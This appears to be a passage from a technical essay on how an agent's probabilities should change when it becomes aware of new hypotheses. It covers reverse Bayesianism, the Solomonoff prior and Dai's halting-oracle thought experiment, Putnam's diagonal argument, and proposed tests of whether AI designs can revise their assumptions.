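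The paper's forward-looking alternative limits the priors of new hypotheses and gives each one the same likelihood on past data as the agent's earlier predictions had. Old evidence then neither helps nor harms a new hypothesis, which restores a form of the guarantee. In the coin example, "60% heads" would start at 0.005 after the first 100 tosses and would need about 260 more tosses to overtake the catch-all. This protects the agent against overfitting, but it also prevents Mercury's orbit from counting as evidence for general relativity.

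### Reverse Bayesianism

Economists reached a similar rule by studying choices. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, considered a person who becomes aware of new actions or consequences. They assumed that this does not change how the person ranks lotteries whose chances are known. Their rule for beliefs is that the ratios between the probabilities of old events stay the same:

P_new(A) / P_new(B) = P_old(A) / P_old(B)

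When an agent uses Bayes's rule to eliminate a possibility, the probabilities of the remaining ones all increase by the same factor. Reverse Bayesianism does the opposite when an agent adds a possibility, reducing the probabilities of all the old ones by the same factor.

The philosopher Richard Bradley applied the rule to two forms of awareness growth. *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (Mahtani, 2021) explains them using Bradley's example of tomorrow's weather. In a *refinement*, the agent divides a possibility it already had. If "cold and cloudy" has probability 0.2 and the agent realises that the air may or may not be humid, the probabilities of the humid and non-humid cases must add up to 0.2. In an *expansion*, the agent adds a possibility that excludes the old ones, such as mist. If "cold and rainy" had probability 0.4 and "cold and snowy" 0.1, and mist gets 0.2, those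 probabilities fall to 0.32 and 0.08, so rain remains four times as probable as snow.

The rule does not determine how much probability to give mist. Karni and Vierø (2016) extended their theory to people who expect to discover things they cannot yet describe. In effect, such people have already set aside some probability for a new possibility.

Agents often learn of new possibilities at the same time as they receive evidence. Piermont's *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) describes a patient who assigns probability 1/2 to having disease A and 1/4 each to B and C. His doctor tells him that C has two variants and that his tests rule out the second. The patient had never considered the variants, so he had no probability to condition on. Piermont's rule is to extend the old probabilities to the new possibilities and then condition. If the patient gives each variant 1/8 and then rules out the second,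 the probabilities become 4/7 for A, 2/7 for B and 1/7 for C.

A is still twice as probable as B, but it is now four times as probable as C instead of twice. Under Piermont's rule, the ratio between two old hypotheses can change only if the evidence contradicts part of one of them. The rule is weak when the evidence contradicts part of every hypothesis the agent had considered. If the doctor instead reports a gene that the patient had never heard of and that could accompany any of the three diseases, the rule permits almost any new probabilities, except that a disease with probability 0 must stay at 0.

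### When the ratios should change

In Mahtani's first counterexample, a guest is staying in a flat that Bob, a tenant, shares with his landlord. The guest hears someone singing in the shower and assigns probability 1/2 to the singer being the landlord and 1/2 to the singer being Bob. Bob is the only tenant the guest has thought of, so "the singer is a tenant" also has probability 1/2. The guest then realizes that there may be another tenant.

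If the ratio between "Bob" and "a tenant" must stay at 1, the other tenant gets probability 0. A more sensible choice keeps the landlord and Bob equal, for example at 0.4 each, and gives the other tenant 0.2. The probability that the singer is a tenant then rises from 0.5 to 0.6.

Her second example has the same structure but requires a different answer. Someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin, and an onlooker believes that the tails side always shows a lion. The onlooker therefore assigns probability 1/2 to each of "heads", "tails" and "lion". The onlooker then learns that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. This should not affect the probability of heads, so the probability of Stonehenge must come entirely from that of the lion. A suitable result is 0.5 for heads, 0.4 for the lion and 0.1 for Stonehenge.

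The landlord corresponds to heads, Bob to the lion and the other tenant to Stonehenge, and the starting probabilities are identical, so no rule that uses only those probabilities can give the right answer in both cases. Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson suggested in 2019 that the ratio between two possibilities should stay fixed only if the new possibility favours neither. Mahtani points out that this works for the flat but not for the coin. Heads and the lion both exclude Stonehenge, so the restricted rule keeps them equal, and if Stonehenge gets 0.2, the probability that a fair coin lands heads falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

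Mahtani concludes that people have attitudes to possibilities they are not consciously considering. A first-time visitor to a communal building would be only mildly surprised to find another tenant besides Bob, while a close friend of both Bob and his landlord would be astonished. These dispositions existed before the possibility came to mind, and they help determine how probabilities should change. This is plausible for people, but a designer would have to build such dispositions into a program, for example by recording which kinds of surprise its reserved probability covers.

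Other counterexamples come from Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*. A filmgoer does not know whether tonight's film is a thriller or a comedy. It then occurs to her that the film's French or German may be easy or difficult. She thinks the cinema's owner would choose easy language, and she associates easy language with thrillers. Suppose she began with a probability of 1/2 for each genre. If she now gives easy language a probability of 0.8, and a thriller 0.7 if the language is easy and 0.4 if it is difficult, the probability of a thriller becomes

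0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.64

The ratio of her probabilities for the two genres rises from 1 to about 1.8, although she has only refined the possibilities she already had. Similarly, once physicists learned of and accepted special relativity, they changed their relative confidence in old claims about whether the measured speed of light depends on the observer's motion.

A defender of the ratio rule can reply that the filmgoer is only correcting careless reasoning, since she already knew about the owner's taste. Steele and Stefánsson answer that she could not have drawn the conclusion until she thought of language difficulty. The defender can also reply that her awareness grows first, leaving the ratios intact, and that she then learns something that changes them. Steele and Stefánsson find this artificial because nothing happens between the two stages that she could learn from. The logical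 uncertainty discussed in earlier sections may answer this objection, since working out how language bears on genre can change a probability without any new observation.

*Awareness revision and belief extension* (Roussos 2024) also separates two stages, in which the agent first revises the set of possibilities it recognises and then extends its probabilities to the new set. Roussos argues that Mahtani's cases show that we need a theory of the first stage before anyone can state a ratio rule for the second. De Canson defends the ordinary Bayesian theory with catch-alls and treats all awareness growth as refinement. On this view, Mahtani's cases differ in where the catch-all lies. In the flat case, it is "someone else is singing", which is separate from the hypotheses about the landlord and Bob. In the coin case, it is "tails with some other design", which is part of the tails hypothesis.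 The ratios are then correct in both cases, provided that the agent already had the right catch-all.

In *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows*, Pettigrew examines whether the standard arguments for Bayes's rule can settle the dispute. Those arguments all support the same response to new evidence, but he finds that they support different rules for growing awareness.

Schipper (2025) raises a more recent objection in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, using an agent that slightly doubts its prior. Suppose the agent is 99% confident in a prior that gives a claim probability 1/2 and 1% confident in one that gives it 2/3. It always acts on the prior it is most confident in. When it becomes aware of a new question, it can extend each prior in many ways. If it divides the 99% equally among 100 extensions of the first prior but considers only one extension of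 the second, each of the 100 gets 0.99% and the one gets the full 1%. The agent then acts on that one, and its probability for the claim jumps from 1/2 to 2/3, even though each step on its own respects the ratio rule.

The jump depends on using only the most trusted prior. An agent that averaged over all its priors would assign a probability of about 0.502 both before and after. Schipper offers the procedure as a generalisation of reverse Bayesianism for experiences that give people reason to rethink their starting assumptions, but still expects the ordinary rule to be widely useful in economics.

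### Relations the agent has not noticed

In all these examples, the agent can see how the new possibility relates to the old ones. The guest knows that another tenant would be a tenant, and the hypotheses of Wenmackers and Romeijn are mutually exclusive by definition. But an agent with limited computing power may state a new hypothesis without knowing whether it contradicts an old one, follows from it or implies it.

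Suppose a program will print a whole number N at the end of a long run. The agent has two hypotheses, A, "N is a multiple of 9", and B, "N is one more than a multiple of 9". Based on earlier runs, it gives A a probability of 0.20 and B 0.60, leaving a reserve of 0.20. Someone then suggests C, "the digits of N add up to 18", which was true of 30% of the outputs in a separate batch of runs. The agent mistakes C for a third rival, although C implies A. It gives C 0.30 and multiplies the other probabilities by 0.7. A falls to 0.14 and B to 0.42, so B is still three times as probable as A, as reverse Bayesianism requires.

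But C implies A. The numbers 10, 100, 1,000 and so on are each one more than a multiple of 9, so any number leaves the same remainder as the sum of its digits when divided by 9. If the digits add up to 18, N is a multiple of 9, so A must be at least as probable as C. A bookmaker who knows this can buy a $1 ticket on A from the agent for 14 cents and sell the agent one on C for 30 cents, gaining at least 16 cents whatever N turns out to be.

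Rescaling cannot fix this. If C stays at 0.30, A must be at least 0.30. Keeping the old ratio would then put B at 0.90 or more, and the total would exceed 1. The agent has to lower the probability of C or change the ratio between A and B.

| Repair | A | B | Neither | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (C as a rival) | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Delete the case where C is true and A is false | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 |
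| Move the probability of C into A | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Treat C as part of the original A | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | at most 0.20 |

Deleting the impossible case is ordinary conditioning, but it eliminates C even though the fact about remainders is no evidence against C. Moving the probability of C into A keeps the evidence for C but makes A more probable than B. Treating C as part of A keeps the old ratio but disregards some of the evidence for C. The choice should depend on the records behind the probabilities, including the number of runs, which the ratio rule leaves out. If the 0.20 comes from a thousand runs and the 0.30 from ten, the agent should lower the probability of C, and if the counts are reversed, it should raise the probability of A.

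The agent would do better if it allowed from the start that C might overlap with A and B. Suppose it treats C as independent of them. When it learns that C implies A, it deletes the cases where C is true and A is false. The probability of A rises from 0.20 to 0.26, while the probabilities of B and C fall to 0.55 and 0.08. The ratio between A and B changes for the reason Piermont gives, since the discovery contradicts part of B but no part of A. C keeps some probability, but how much depends heavily on the assumption of independence.

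A new hypothesis can also restate an old one. In 1925 Werner Heisenberg proposed a theory of atoms that used tables of numbers, and in 1926 Erwin Schrödinger proposed one that used waves. Schrödinger soon argued that the two were mathematically equivalent. A physicist who had listed Heisenberg's theory and then took a separate share of the reserve for Schrödinger's would have counted the same predictions twice. The physicist would have to merge the two entries and decide whether their combined probability was too high. No program can determine for every pair of programs whether they will always make the same predictions, so an agent cannot always rule out duplicates before it adds a hypothesis.

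Mahtani describes a philosopher who has considered three propositions for some time and then realises how they are related. The philosopher's probabilities change, although she has gained no evidence and become aware of no new proposition. Mahtani regards this as a general challenge for Bayesians. An agent may therefore have to revise its probabilities long after adding a hypothesis, whenever it discovers a new relation by computation.

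An agent can rarely check every relation in advance. With twenty existing hypotheses, a new one could imply or follow from any of them, which gives 40 implications to check. It could also conflict with a combination of them that is consistent on its own, and there are more than a million combinations. The agent should therefore keep the data and arguments behind its probabilities as well as the probabilities. In the case of N, the agent could not choose a repair from the numbers 0.20, 0.60 and 0.30 alone, but it could have chosen one using the records of the earlier runs.

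## Hypotheses that no program can evaluate

An agent that keeps its records can correct many mistakes about a new hypothesis as it computes more. But some hypotheses make predictions that no program can fully derive, however long it runs. One such hypothesis is that a box's nth light is green exactly when the nth computer program eventually stops. In 2005 a story about a similar box started a long online dispute over whether a Bayesian agent could ever believe that such a box exists. The agent in the story uses the Solomonoff prior, which covers every computable way of generating observations.

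### The Solomonoff prior and its guarantee

Ray Solomonoff proposed this prior in 1964 for predicting any sequence of bits (zeros and ones), and Leonid Levin later made it rigorous. Its definition uses a universal machine, which can run any program. Someone tosses a fair coin for each bit of input, and the machine treats the results as a program. The prior probability M(x) of a string x is the chance that the machine's output begins with x:

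M(x) = the sum of 2^-|p| over all programs p whose output begins with x

|p| is the length of p in bits, and the sum leaves out programs that only add unused bits to a shorter program. A 20-bit program contributes about one in a million, and a 30-bit program about one in a billion. To forecast whether the next bit after x is 1, the agent divides M(x followed by 1) by M(x).

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, explains that the same prior is a weighted mixture that contains every computable predictor. Suppose a predictor q has weight 2^-k in the mixture. The mixture's probability for any string is at least its share from q, so

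M(x) ≥ 2^-k × q(x)

A predictor's total log loss is the surprise score, in bits, from the coin example. Taking logarithms of the inequality shows that the mixture's total loss exceeds q's by at most k bits, even after a million observations. For example, if q has weight 2^-20 and a total loss of 500 bits on a sequence, the mixture's total loss is at most 520 bits.

This bound holds for every sequence, whatever produced it. Solomonoff's better-known result assumes that a computable process generates the bits, and shows that the mixture's forecasts then converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, defend the assumption by claiming that computable processes include essentially any conceivable natural environment. Sterkenburg finds this claim hard to evaluate, and quotes the statistician Mark Schervish's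 remark that, as far as he knows, nature is not under the same computability restrictions as statisticians.

### Dai's box

The computer engineer Wei Dai (2005), in *is induction unformalizable?*, imagined aliens who offer to sell black boxes that work as halting oracles, answering one question an hour. Scientists test a free sample in every way they can think of and find no mistake, but the AI that protects Earth from fraud forbids the sale. The AI has the Solomonoff prior, so it gives halting oracles probability 0 and attributes the correct answers to chance. Dai concluded that the prior does not capture what people mean by learning from experience, because people would eventually believe the aliens.

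The Solomonoff prior provably assigns probability 0 to the hypothesis that a box correctly reports whether each program halts. If an infinite sequence has positive probability under this prior, some program can print it, but no program can print the correct answers for all programs. Bayes's rule then keeps the hypothesis at probability 0 whatever the box outputs.

The AI could still predict the box's answers well, without putting them down to chance. Suppose the scientists ask about the first million programs in order. A short program can print all the correct answers if it contains the count of those programs that eventually stop. It runs all million side by side until that many have stopped, then marks the rest as running forever. The count takes about 20 bits, so the AI's total loss on a million answers is at most 20 bits plus the length of the remaining code. A fair-coin predictor would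 lose a million bits. The AI also forecasts the box far better than the scientists, who do not know the count. But every longer run of answers needs a new count, so the probability of the whole run falls slowly towards 0, and the claim that the box is right about all programs never gets any probability.

### Forecasting the box without believing in it

Dai (2009), in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, returned to the question in an exchange with Demski and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI. Yudkowsky replied that the prior is meant to do as well as any computable way of reasoning about the universe, including reasoning about uncomputable things, and is not meant to assume that the universe is computable. If a scientist's brain works computably, the mixture contains a predictor that makes the scientist's forecasts, so the scientist can beat the mixture by only a limited number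 of bits. Dai agreed that a computable person could not win such a prediction game.

The mixture also contains predictors that use the box's answers to forecast other events, such as whether a program that the box reports as stopping will stop when somebody runs it. These predictors gain weight if their forecasts keep succeeding. An AI that chose purchases by the observations it expected could then have good reason to approve buying the box.

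But the AI can predict what a believer would say without sharing the belief, just as an atheist can predict the words of a prayer. One predictor in the mixture may simulate a scientist who announces that the box is an oracle, which leads the AI to expect that announcement. The simulated scientist contributes probabilities only for observations, so it does not assign a probability to the claim that the box is right about every program, which no observation could express.

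Whether the zero is a defect therefore depends on what a prior is for. If a prior only has to supply forecasts, and total log loss is the right way to score them, the bound shows that Yudkowsky is right. If it should also represent beliefs about what the world contains, assigning 0 to something that people can describe and consider merely unlikely is a defect, however good the forecasts are. Dai's later *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* leaves open whether an AI that approximates the prior would do as well as any other agent we could build, even without correct beliefs.

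### Impostors

A computable device with enormous resources could pass every test that scientists can check. But if it runs each program for 10^100 steps and reports "never stops" if the program is still running, a tester who suspects this can submit a program that counts to 10^101 and then stops. The tester knows without running the program that it stops, so the device's wrong answer shows that it cannot always tell whether a program stops.

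A better impostor looks for proofs. It reports "stops" if Peano arithmetic has a proof of at most L symbols that the program stops, and "never stops" otherwise. The counting program no longer exposes it, because a short proof shows that the count ends. A tester who guesses the rule can instead write a diagonal program D, which does the opposite of what the impostor's rule implies:

1. D searches all proofs of at most L symbols for a proof that D stops.
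2. If it finds one, it runs forever.
3. If it finds none, it stops.

A proof that D stops would make D run forever, so if the axioms prove only truths, no such proof exists and D stops. A real oracle outputs "stops", but the impostor outputs "never stops".

Nobody could confirm this by running D, because with 20 symbols and L = 1,000 there are about 10^1301 strings to search. The tester has to guess the impostor's rule and rely on the argument that the axioms are sound. An impostor that adds "Peano arithmetic is sound" to its axioms can repeat the tester's argument as a short proof and give the right answer. The tester can write a new diagonal program for that impostor, but another impostor will pass.

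Hal Finney (2005), in *Re: is induction unformalizable?*, had a more practical worry: if P = NP and the aliens have a fast method for solving NP problems, their box could solve puzzles that seem hopeless to us without being an oracle. Dai (2005), replying under the same title, suggested generating a random solution first and then building a hard problem around it, as people can do for finding the shortest route through many cities. Testers could then check answers they could not have found themselves. A box with only the aliens' fast method would also pass, so the test shows that the box is powerful but not that it is an oracle.

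The impostors support Yudkowsky's view that assigning zero probability to a real oracle does not worsen any checkable forecast. The zero still matters to someone who wants beliefs and not only forecasts. As the tests eliminate one impostor after another, a person may reasonably come to think that a real oracle is the simpler explanation, but the Solomonoff agent can only move its probability to impostors that have not failed yet.

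### When a good log score is not enough

Dai also looked for cases where the prior would lead to worse decisions. In one game, an opponent with a halting oracle works out which bit the Solomonoff agent thinks more likely and produces the other, so the agent's best guess is wrong every time. A player who always guesses 0 is right infinitely often, because if the agent expected 0 forever, it would see only 1s and eventually expect 1.

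Yudkowsky answered that the bound concerns log loss and still holds. A fair-coin predictor loses one bit per round. If that predictor has weight 2^-10, the agent's total loss can exceed the predictor's by at most 10 bits. Each time the agent gives the wrong bit a probability of 0.6, it loses 0.32 bits more than the predictor, so it can do this at most 31 times. The agent keeps making errors, but its forecasts must approach 1/2, so the errors become very small. Yudkowsky was right about log loss and Dai was right about the number of correct guesses, which is the measure that matters to a player paid for guessing correctly.

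The bound also applies only to the total. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, cite a proof that there is a sequence in which every second bit repeats the one before it, yet the prior's probability for the repeated bits keeps dropping below a fixed value less than 1. A person who noticed the pattern could predict those bits with certainty. The prior must recover its losses on the repeated bits through its predictions of the other bits, since its total cannot fall more than k bits behind.

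Dai's other examples use the busy beaver number BB(n), the largest number of steps taken by any program with n instructions that eventually stops. No program can compute BB(n) for every n, since running a program for that many steps would reveal whether it ever stops. Suppose a person believes that the next bit is 0 with probability 1/BB(100), and a correct guess of 0 pays $BB(101). The person cannot compute either number but can prove that BB(101) is larger, so the bet is worth more than $1. Dai argued that an agent can use an uncomputable prior to make decisions as long as it can prove which choice is better. For choices it cannot rank by proof, he said, the agent would need a theory of mathematical uncertainty, which he did not have.

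When Yudkowsky asked for a more natural case, Dai offered a sequence of BB(1) ones, a zero, BB(2) ones, a zero, BB(4) ones, and so on. Betting on 0 pays 1 if the bit is 0, and betting on 1 always pays 2^-100. A person who knows the rule always bets on 1, because no computable strategy can locate the later zeros. According to Dai, the Solomonoff agent keeps betting on 0 at rounds with a simple description, such as twice the length of the last run, and so falls behind the person without limit. This example is less convincing than the game with the opponent, because the person starts out knowing the rule and Dai did not prove that the agent would keep making a bet that had failed after every earlier run.

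### Richer languages and the Berry paradox

An obvious remedy is to allow more hypotheses. Demski's prior draws sentences instead of programs. If its language has a word for the lights, "for every n, light n is green exactly when program n stops" is a single consistent sentence, so it gets a positive probability. The prior can then handle Dai's original box, because its language can describe halting without computing it.

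Dai had considered two extensions of his own. If the prior uses programs that can consult a halting oracle, it can represent the aliens' box, but it gives probability 0 to a box that predicts whether those more powerful programs stop. If the prior instead weights objects by the length of their descriptions in set theory, it gives probability 0 to a device that recognises every truth of set theory. The language of set theory cannot define its own truths, by Tarski's theorem, so the device has no finite description in that language.

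A commenter on Dai's list objected that such a device may be impossible, since someone could ask it to judge the sentence "The device will answer 'no' to this sentence." Dai replied that the device only has to judge sentences of the logic, not sentences about the universe that contains it. His reply avoids the contradiction, but it means that the universe must be richer than anything the agent's language can describe.

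Dai's most general argument adapts the Berry paradox, which concerns the phrase "the smallest whole number not definable in under sixty letters". The phrase seems to define that number in under sixty letters. Dai replaces definability with probability. Let P be any prior over whole numbers, and let N be the tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes from the Benford test. The probabilities add up to at most 1, so some numbers have a probability below 1/N. Let x be the smallest such number.

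The phrase "the smallest number to which P gives less than 1/N" is a short description of x, unless the definition of P is astronomically long. If the whole description takes 1,000 bits, a prior that favoured short descriptions would give x a probability of about 2^-1000, or 10^-301. This is vastly more than 1/N, but by definition P gives x less than 1/N. So P does not favour everything that has a short description, and the same argument applies to any prior that replaces it.

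Another commenter objected that the phrase does not let anyone compute x, so the Solomonoff prior rightly ignores it. Dai answered that uncomputable physics might allow someone to build a device that finds x and shows it to us. Demski asked whether the argument depended on judging hypotheses by length alone, and Dai gave a version that does not. He defined a prior P′ that gives 1/3^n to the smallest number whose probability under P is below 1/T(n), where T(n) grows extremely fast and T(3) = N. Elsewhere P′ is a scaled-down copy of P. For n = 2, P′ gives the chosen number at least 847 billion times as much probability as P does. This ratio grows without limit as n increases, so no constant k can bound how many bits P loses to P′.

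This proves that no definable prior can match every definable prior as the Solomonoff prior matches every computable one. A computable person may still be unable to exploit the gap, because P′ may be uncomputable even when P is computable. Demski pointed out that the Solomonoff prior is not the only prior with a guarantee against computable predictors, since other uncomputable priors dominate it and so have the same guarantee.

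### Putnam's diagonal argument

An agent that has to run on a computer faces the gap even among computable sequences. In 1963, Putnam objected to Carnap's inductive logic by proving that no computable method can learn every computable pattern. Sterkenburg's short version of the proof works like the earlier construction of coin tosses that a computable prior predicts badly. For any computable predictor, a program can print, at each step, a bit to which the predictor gives probability at most 1/2.

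For example, a predictor could give the next bit a probability of (number of ones so far + 1) / (number of bits so far + 2) of being 1. When the two bits are equally likely, the program prints 0.

| Bits so far | Probability of 1 | Next bit | Probability of that bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 01 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 010 | 2/5 | 1 | 2/5 |
| 0101 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
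| 01010 | 3/7 | 1 | 3/7 |

The resulting sequence alternates. The predictor gives its first six bits a probability of 1/140, which is worse than a fair coin's 1/64. It never gives the next bit a probability above 1/2, so it loses at least one bit in every round, while the program that generates the sequence could predict it with no loss.

A designer can add the alternating sequence to the predictor's list of patterns, but this creates a new predictor with its own diagonal sequence. The Solomonoff prior avoids this problem only because no program can compute its forecasts.

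Sterkenburg shows that a weaker form of computability does not help. A program can approach M(x) from below by running all programs side by side and adding 2^-|p| whenever one prints x. But a forecast is a ratio of two such quantities, so it can move either way as the estimates improve. If a program could approach the forecasts from below, it could print 1s until it confirmed that the forecast for another 1 was above 1/2, then print a 0, and repeat. This would produce a computable sequence on which the forecasts fail infinitely often, contrary to Solomonoff's convergence theorem. For limit-computable predictors, Putnam's original construction works again with a halting oracle, and similar arguments apply at every higher level.

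### How far from computable the ideals are

Leike and Hutter worked out exactly how uncomputable several versions of the prior are. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) does the same for AIXI, a theoretical agent that chooses the actions with the highest expected reward under a version of the prior for interactive environments.

| Quantity | What a program can do |
|---|---|
| Probability M(x) of a string | approach it from below |
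| Forecast of the next bit | approach it, without knowing how close it is |
| M rescaled so that the two next-bit forecasts add up to 1 | approach it, without knowing how close it is |
| M without programs that stop printing | not even approach it, for some universal machines |
| AIXI's exact choice of action | not even approach it |
| A choice within a fixed margin of AIXI's best | approach it, without knowing how close it is |

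The rescaling is necessary because some programs stop printing, so the forecasts for 0 and 1 can add up to less than 1. The seemingly cleaner alternative of removing those programs requires knowing which programs print forever, which makes the prior harder to compute. Leike and Hutter hold that an ideal is useless in practice unless it is at least limit computable. The forecasts meet that standard, but Mercier and colleagues' objection to limit computable quantities still applies to them.

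An agent must also at some point stop refining its estimate and issue a forecast. Sterkenburg notes that if a program decides when to stop, the whole procedure is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it.

### Neth's dilemma

The Solomonoff prior depends on the choice of universal machine. After ten zeros, a prior based on one machine may favour another zero, while one based on a different machine favours a switch to ones. Defenders reply that these differences fade as data accumulate, because any two Solomonoff priors converge with probability 1. Sterkenburg adds that for every pair there are some sequences on which they never agree. Critics also object that the prior is uncomputable, and defenders reply that a machine can approximate it.

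Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that the two replies, approximation and convergence, conflict. By Putnam's argument, each computable approximation gives probability 0 to some computable sequence. Different approximations can rule out different sequences, so they need not converge. A defender who relies on approximation therefore has to justify the choice of machine without appealing to convergence, while one who relies on convergence has a prior that nobody can use.

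The conflict appears, for example, between the predictor in the table above and a second one that gives half its starting weight to the first and half to strict alternation. If the bits alternate, the second predictor gives strict alternation a probability of 0.993 after six bits and becomes nearly certain of each next bit. The first never gives the next bit a probability above 1/2, so their predictions diverge as data accumulate. Both count as approximations in a loose sense, since Sterkenburg observes that any computable predictor approximates some Solomonoff prior, given a suitable universal machine and suitable limits on the search.

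A physical machine acts on the numbers it computes. A defender could say that the agent's real prior is the uncomputable one and that these numbers are only a tool for approximating it, but it is hard to see what would make the uncomputable prior the agent's own.

The dilemma also weakens Yudkowsky's reply about the box. His guarantee covers every computable scientist only because the ideal mixture contains them all. A real machine can mix a thousand predictors with equal weight, and its total log loss will be at most about 10 bits more than the best predictor's. But if none of the thousand treats the box's answers as reliable, the machine isn't guaranteed to do nearly as well as a scientist who does.

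## Judging whether an AI design can re-examine its assumptions

A machine that mixes a thousand predictors can shift weight among them, but it cannot use one outside that set. How serious this limit is depends on what else in the design can change. An agent might revise its list of hypotheses, the probabilities it assigns them, the language and axioms it uses to state them, or its update rule. A design may handle one of these well and be unable to change another, so a designer should test each separately.

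An agent with more memory would still need such revisions, because the world may react to what the agent believes. Demski and Garrabrant compare the agent to someone mapping a road that is still under construction. If the builders look at each map and then build the road somewhere else, no map can be right, however many the mapmaker considers. An agent playing rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who can predict it has the same problem. They warn that when none of the agent's hypotheses is true, its probabilities may swing forever or be badly calibrated, its estimates of averages may be arbitrarily wrong, and it may misidentify causes.

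### Four tests

To test the probabilities, the designer can first generate data from a listed hypothesis and check that this hypothesis gains probability. A harder test uses data that fall between two hypotheses. *Radical Probabilism*, an essay by Demski, describes an agent that considers only two biased coins while the real coin is fair. Suppose the two hypotheses give heads probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3, and the agent starts with equal priors. Each head doubles the odds in favour of 2/3, and each tail halves them. After 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 100, so the agent gives one hypothesis odds of around 10^30 to 1. But the difference returns to zero infinitely often, and the agent keeps switching between practical certainty in one hypothesis and practical certainty in the other. While it is certain, it loses about 0.085 bits more per toss than if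 it had kept its priors. The designer can therefore recognise this failure by swings in the probabilities that do not shrink as data accumulate.

The designer can test the agent's list of hypotheses by leaving one off, generating data from it, and checking whether the agent notices and then adds a hypothesis that predicts better. An agent fails if it becomes nearly certain of a listed hypothesis that predicts worse than a simple benchmark, such as a fair coin. The omitted hypotheses should come from many different families, including some the agent's builder did not have in mind, because a stand-in likelihood that detected a coin with the wrong bias missed the alternating coin.

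To test whether an agent can revise its axioms, the designer needs to give it axioms with a hidden contradiction, like the one Russell found in Frege's laws. Once the agent has derived the contradiction, the designer checks whether it still gives usable probabilities and whether it can drop an axiom. To test whether the agent can revise its language, the designer can supply data that follow a rule the agent cannot state, such as the lights that show which programs stop, and track the length of the agent's best description of the data. For fair coin tosses, this length grows by one bit per toss. For the lights, it grows without limit, but only by about one bit each time the number of lights doubles. If the description keeps lengthening in this slow, regular way, the agent probably lacks a word for the rule.

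The updating rule is the hardest to test because the agent uses it to interpret the test. One method is to look for an error that the rule keeps repeating. Suppose an agent gives each of a thousand claims a probability of 0.8, and 900 of them turn out to be true. If the agent can improve its rule, it should give about 0.9 to later claims of the same sort instead of repeating the error. But an agent that accepts every change to its beliefs would also pass, so the designer should also try a harmful change. "Radical Probabilism" describes a hypothetical pill that rearranges a person's beliefs at random. The equivalent for a machine is a memory fault that sets some of its probabilities to 0.99. A sound agent warned of the fault should give no weight to the beliefs it will have afterwards.

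All these tests examine what an agent does, so a designer can also run them on a trained language model. For example, the designer can generate new arithmetical claims, ask the model for a probability for each one, and then compute the answers. New claims keep the model from recalling answers it saw in training. A model that passes behaves well on claims of that kind, but passing does not make it a logical inductor or give it the guarantees of the formal methods.

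### How five designs do

The table applies the tests to five designs from earlier sections.

| Design | Probabilities | List | Language and axioms | Updating rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully coherent prior | respond to observation, not calculation | already includes all the language can state | fixed | fixed |
| Local algebra | respond to both | can grow, with outside judgement | contradiction visible, repair unspecified | change of context, no rule for it |
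| Logical inductor | settle in the limit | grows to include every fast trader | can add axioms, not withdraw built-in ones | adapts within a fixed market |
| List with a reserve | reliable if the truth is listed | raises an alarm | fixed | fixed |
| Solomonoff prior | reliable if a computable process generates the data | already includes every computable predictor | fixed | can imitate other rules |

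The entries for the fully coherent prior assume that it gives every consistent sentence a positive probability, as Demski's does. Its list includes everything the language can state. However, because it is logically omniscient, calculation cannot change its probabilities, and conditioning cannot lower the probability of 1 that it gives its axioms.

An agent with a local algebra learns from calculation as well as observation. It can add a hypothesis by enlarging its stock of sentences, but it needs outside judgement to choose the new sentence's probability. A contradiction like the one in Frege's laws is obvious, but the theory doesn't specify how to repair it. Gaifman's shifting contexts would let the agent revise more, but he gives no rule for when to shift.

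A logical inductor passes the fair-coin test because its prices converge. Its designer is also unlikely to omit a useful pattern, since the algorithm eventually includes every trader that a fast program can run. As wealth shifts among traders, the market responds to evidence in new ways, so it can correct the agent's habit of assigning 0.8 when 0.9 would be right, even though the procedure for setting prices stays the same.

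An agent that lists hypotheses and reserves some probability for unlisted ones still needs a way to recognise that its list has failed. In a talk, Demski asked how an agent can use the hypothesis "I don't have a good hypothesis" if that hypothesis makes no predictions. Giving it a stand-in likelihood only partly solves the problem, as the alternating coin showed. Somebody else, or another program, still has to propose the missing hypothesis.

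The Solomonoff prior contains predictors that follow other updating rules. If one of them forecasts better because it corrects its own calibration, it gains weight, and the agent's forecasts come to resemble that predictor's. Demski and Garrabrant defend AIXI, the agent built on this prior, much as Yudkowsky defended the prior itself, but they add that this defence applies only to AIXI's predictions. The existing results about AIXI's actions assume that the true environment is one of those it considers.

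The fully coherent prior and the Solomonoff prior do well in the column for lists because no machine can run them. A program that approximates either one considers only finitely many hypotheses at a time. Unless it can detect that a hypothesis is missing, it does worse on this test than a short list with a reserve.

### Why a prior recommends itself

There is a simple argument that even a very intelligent agent would not notice that its prior is bad and choose another. An agent that gives heads a probability of 0.8 expects to lose 0.72 bits on the next toss if it announces 0.8, 0.85 bits if it announces 0.6, and 1 bit if it announces 0.5. Likewise, an agent's present prior implies that switching to any other fixed prior would give forecasts that are no better and usually worse.

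This remains true when the prior excludes the truth. The agent with two biased coins gives probability 0 to a fair coin, so it also gives probability 0 to the endless swings that a fair coin causes. "Radical Probabilism" presents this defence in an imaginary dialogue, where a Bayesian asks why he should care about performing badly in a world he is certain he does not inhabit. The reply is that the real world is never among the possibilities he considers. The Bayesian's defence shows that his prior is consistent with itself, but that doesn't give a designer a reason to trust it.

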